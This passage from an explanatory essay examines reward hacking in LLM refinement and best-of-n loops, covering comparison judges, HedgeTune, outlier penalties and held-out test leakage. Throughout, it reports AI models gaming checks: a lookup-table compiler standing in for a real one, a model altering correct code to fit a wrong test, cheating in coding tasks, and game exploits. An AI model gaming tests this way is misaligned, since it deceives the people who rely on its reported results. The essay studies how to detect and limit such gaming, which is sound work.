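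This trap mainly catches answers copied from an answer key. It would have missed the lookup-table compiler in *SpecBench*, which took its stored outputs from GCC and so would have failed an impossible case just as a real compiler would. A planted case must also stay out of the generator's feedback. Otherwise the model may damage correct work to pass it, as in the *COBALT* example, where a model changed a program to fit a wrong test answer.

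A judge can also compare two versions instead of scoring each one. Dharna and colleagues quote a researcher on Rainbow Teaming, a project that searched for prompts that make a language model give unsafe answers. The original evaluator estimated the probability that an answer was unsafe. The search filled its collection with strange prompts that made the evaluator mistake safe answers for unsafe ones. The team switched to a comparison-based judge. The researcher says it "proved more resilient" but gives no measurements.

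Comparing versions instead of scoring each one may help, because comparisons cancel any generosity that applies equally to both versions and have no maximum score. Once GPT-4 had given the translation about diabetic rats a perfect score, no later version could replace it, but a judge that compared translations could still have chosen a different one. However, a judge that favors ornate prose will also favor it in comparisons. If the judge's preferences are inconsistent, each version can beat the one before it and the last can still be worse than the first draft, so it makes sense to compare the latest version with the original as well as with its predecessor.

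### Less pressure on the score

If nobody can fix the judge, the simplest way to rely on it less is to run fewer rounds. One revision was nearly enough for the essays but would often be too little for a compiler or a database. The right number of rounds depends on the task and can't be determined from the proxy score alone.

For best-of-n, Khalaf and colleagues turn this choice into a calculation. Their method, HedgeTune, needs a sample of outputs with both a proxy score and a measure of true quality. It converts each proxy score to a percentile *u* between 0 and 1 and uses the sample to estimate *r*(*u*), the average quality at that percentile. It then finds the number of drafts *n* at which drawing more stops helping, by solving

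∫₀¹ *r*(*u*)(1 + *n* ln *u*)*u*ⁿ⁻¹ d*u* = 0.

Suppose quality is *u* − *u*¹⁰, which rises with the score over roughly the first three-quarters of the range and then falls to zero. With *n* drafts, the selected draft has an average quality of *n*/(*n* + 1) − *n*/(*n* + 10). This peaks at *n* = √10, and the best whole number of drafts is 3. Average quality is 0.52 with 3 drafts, compared with 0.41 with one and 0.29 with 20.

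HedgeTune can also keep *n* fixed and make the selection less strict, using a method called soft best-of-n. The chance of picking a draft with score *s* is then proportional to *e*^(λ*s*). Setting λ to 0 ignores the scores, while a very large λ almost always picks the top draft. Khalaf and colleagues tested this on 60,000 responses to one prompt, with a proxy they had made misleading for the highest-scoring responses. Even when the proxy was wrong for only the top 5 per cent, a well-chosen λ gave about 10 per cent more true reward than ordinary best-of-n once *n* reached about 50. In other tests, a separate reward model stood in for true quality. When the proxy always disagreed with that model, it was best to ignore the scores entirely (λ = 0).

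The calibration needs real measurements of quality. If a model's estimates are used instead, the model's errors carry over into the result. The method also assumes that the quality curve turns at most once. On a curve that turns several times, like the example in the last section, the equation's solution could be a low point or the lower of two peaks.

Yu and colleagues adjust the score instead of the number of drafts. Reward models tend to be least reliable on outputs unlike those they learned from, so the method, called caution, penalises unusual outputs. A small network learns to predict the reward model's internal features on typical responses. When the network's prediction for a new response is poor, the response is probably unusual. With α for the prediction error and λ for the strength of the penalty, the adjusted score is

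proxy score − λα.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers when each method chose from 512 responses by a small Llama model. The network had learned only from responses to school mathematics problems, so the other two columns test whether the penalty carries over to different material.

| Method of selection | School mathematics | Harder mathematics | Hard reasoning tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
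| Reward model alone | 71.5% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| Reward model with penalty | 81.1% | 10.1% | 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 80.3% | 11.9% | 22.1% |

The penalty clearly helped, but on two of the three sets, using it alone to choose the most typical response worked better than any use of the reward model's scores. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from relying less on a poor reward model. The penalty would do little against an exploit that the language model produces often, since that would look typical, and it could reject a good answer for being original.

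Both studies tested only one round of selection, so it isn't clear that either method would work in a refinement loop. A tenth draft may be unlike any first attempt, and a penalty based on first attempts would then lower the scores of good and bad late drafts alike. HedgeTune would also need quality measurements from later rounds, because the relation between score and quality can change as the drafts change.

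### When a held-out measure becomes part of the score

A loop can also end when a held-out measure stops improving. This works well only while the measure stays largely independent of the loop. If the loop checks the measure every round and keeps the version that scores best, the held-out score becomes part of the proxy, and luck will inflate the score of the version it keeps.

Suppose a program would pass 80 per cent of all the tests a user might write, and ten revisions leave that rate unchanged. The loop checks each of the 11 versions on the same eight held-out tests, and each result is independent of the others. A single version has a 17 per cent chance of passing all eight (0.8⁸), but the chance that at least one of the 11 does is 87 per cent. The loop would then return that version with a perfect held-out score, although it is no better than the others.

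Information from the held-out tests can leak even if the generator never sees them, because their results are used to decide whether to keep a version or stop. A researcher who reads the held-out failures and adds a sentence to the prompt leaks much more.

Wahi limits the leak by fixing the held-out cases at the start and hiding them from the models that diagnose failures and edit the prompt. After each round, the system reads only the overall held-out pass rate, and it warns if the training rate rises while the held-out rate doesn't. In the largest collection, with 81 training cases and 19 held-out ones, the two pass rates rose by 11.1 and 10.5 points. This is weak evidence that the improvement carries over to unseen cases, because the held-out gain is only two cases and rerunning an unchanged collection can move the result by one case. Wahi nevertheless considers a coincidence unlikely.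 Other held-out sets had only four to eight cases.

Even a small held-out set can catch a collapse in performance. In *SpecBench*, the genuine C compiler passed 43 per cent of the held-out tests, while the lookup table that replaced it passed none. The genuine compiler would pass at least one of eight randomly chosen tests about 99 per cent of the time, so a single check of that size at the end of the run would almost certainly have shown that it was better. Detecting a smaller difference, such as 80 versus 83 per cent, takes far more tests.

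If a loop needs frequent checks, the user can keep two hidden test sets, using one to decide when to stop and leaving the other unopened until the loop has finished. The result on the unopened set is a fair estimate unless someone restarts the loop after a disappointing result and reuses that set. The user can also measure quality after every round on pilot tasks and use the results to choose a stopping round for new tasks of the same kind. That round won't suit every new task, but this method leaves the new tasks' hidden tests untouched. Checks can use far more tokens than revisions. In Wahi's 100-case run, testing used about 45 million tokens, while diagnosing failures, editing the prompt and grading the edit used about 15,000.

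### Whether stronger models drift less

A stronger model seems to help in some loops. GPT-4 drifted less than GPT-3.5 on the essays, and the more capable models had smaller gaps in *SpecBench*. Xu and colleagues conclude that larger models show less self-bias, although GPT-4's bias grew more than GPT-3.5's in their human ratings.

Other experiments had the opposite result. In the checklist experiment, the more capable models found the exploit more often and sooner. In the circle-packing search, the checker flagged programs by GPT-5.2-Codex but none by the weaker GPT-5.1-Codex-mini. The checker was also GPT-5.1-Codex-mini, so it might have missed its own exploits. That probably doesn't fully explain the difference, because GPT-5.1-Codex-mini produced no impossible scores even in the runs without a checker.

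Cheating doesn't always rise or fall steadily with a model's ability. In Ghosh's coding experiment, Claude Sonnet 5.5 cheated far more often than the stronger Opus 5.5 or the weaker Haiku 5.5. Differences in training could matter as much as differences in ability.

Two accounts in Dharna and colleagues suggest that greater ability could either limit drift or increase it. In one, an agent playing the dungeon game NetHack had to reach a character called the Oracle. It learned to stay on the first level and eat a yellow mould that causes hallucinations. Other monsters then changed appearance at random, and when one next to the agent looked like the Oracle, the game counted this as success. Earlier methods had not found this exploit, and the researchers suspected that the new agent found it because it explored the game more thoroughly.

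In Minecraft, a glitch let an agent collect the reward for a crafting table without making a usable one. An agent that had first learned from the opening minutes of human games, when players make basic tools, didn't get stuck exploiting the glitch. The account suggests that an agent has little reason to keep using the exploit once it can earn larger rewards with real tools. Both agents learned through training, so these cases illustrate the idea but don't measure drift within a context.

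One possible explanation for most of these results is that more capable models are better at both honest work and finding exploits. Suppose a run lasts up to ten rounds and ends as soon as the model solves the task honestly or finds an exploit. The table gives invented chances for two models on a task that has an honest solution and on one that doesn't.

| Task | Model | Honest solution, per round | Exploit, per round | Runs ending in an exploit |
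|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solvable | Weaker | 5% | 2% | 15% |
| Solvable | Stronger | 40% | 4% | 9% |
| Impossible | Weaker | 0% | 2% | 18% |
| Impossible | Stronger | 0% | 4% | 34% |

The stronger model is twice as good at finding exploits on both tasks. It uses fewer of them on the solvable task because it usually finishes the honest work first. On the impossible task, no honest solution can end the run early, so the stronger model uses more exploits than the weaker one. The checklist experiment was like the impossible task. *SpecBench* is closer to the solvable one, but its gap also includes ordinary programming failures, so a smaller gap among stronger models doesn't show that they used fewer exploits.

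A direct test would run several models from one family on solvable and impossible versions of the same tasks, recording honest solutions and exploits separately at each round. Zhong and colleagues' coding tasks already come in both versions. If this reading is right, the share of runs ending in an exploit should fall with ability on the solvable tasks and rise with it on the impossible ones. If the share instead stayed level or fell on the impossible tasks, stronger models' training against cheating may be offsetting their greater skill at finding exploits. Giving one model different amounts of time to reason would be a cleaner comparison, because its ability would change while its training stayed the same.
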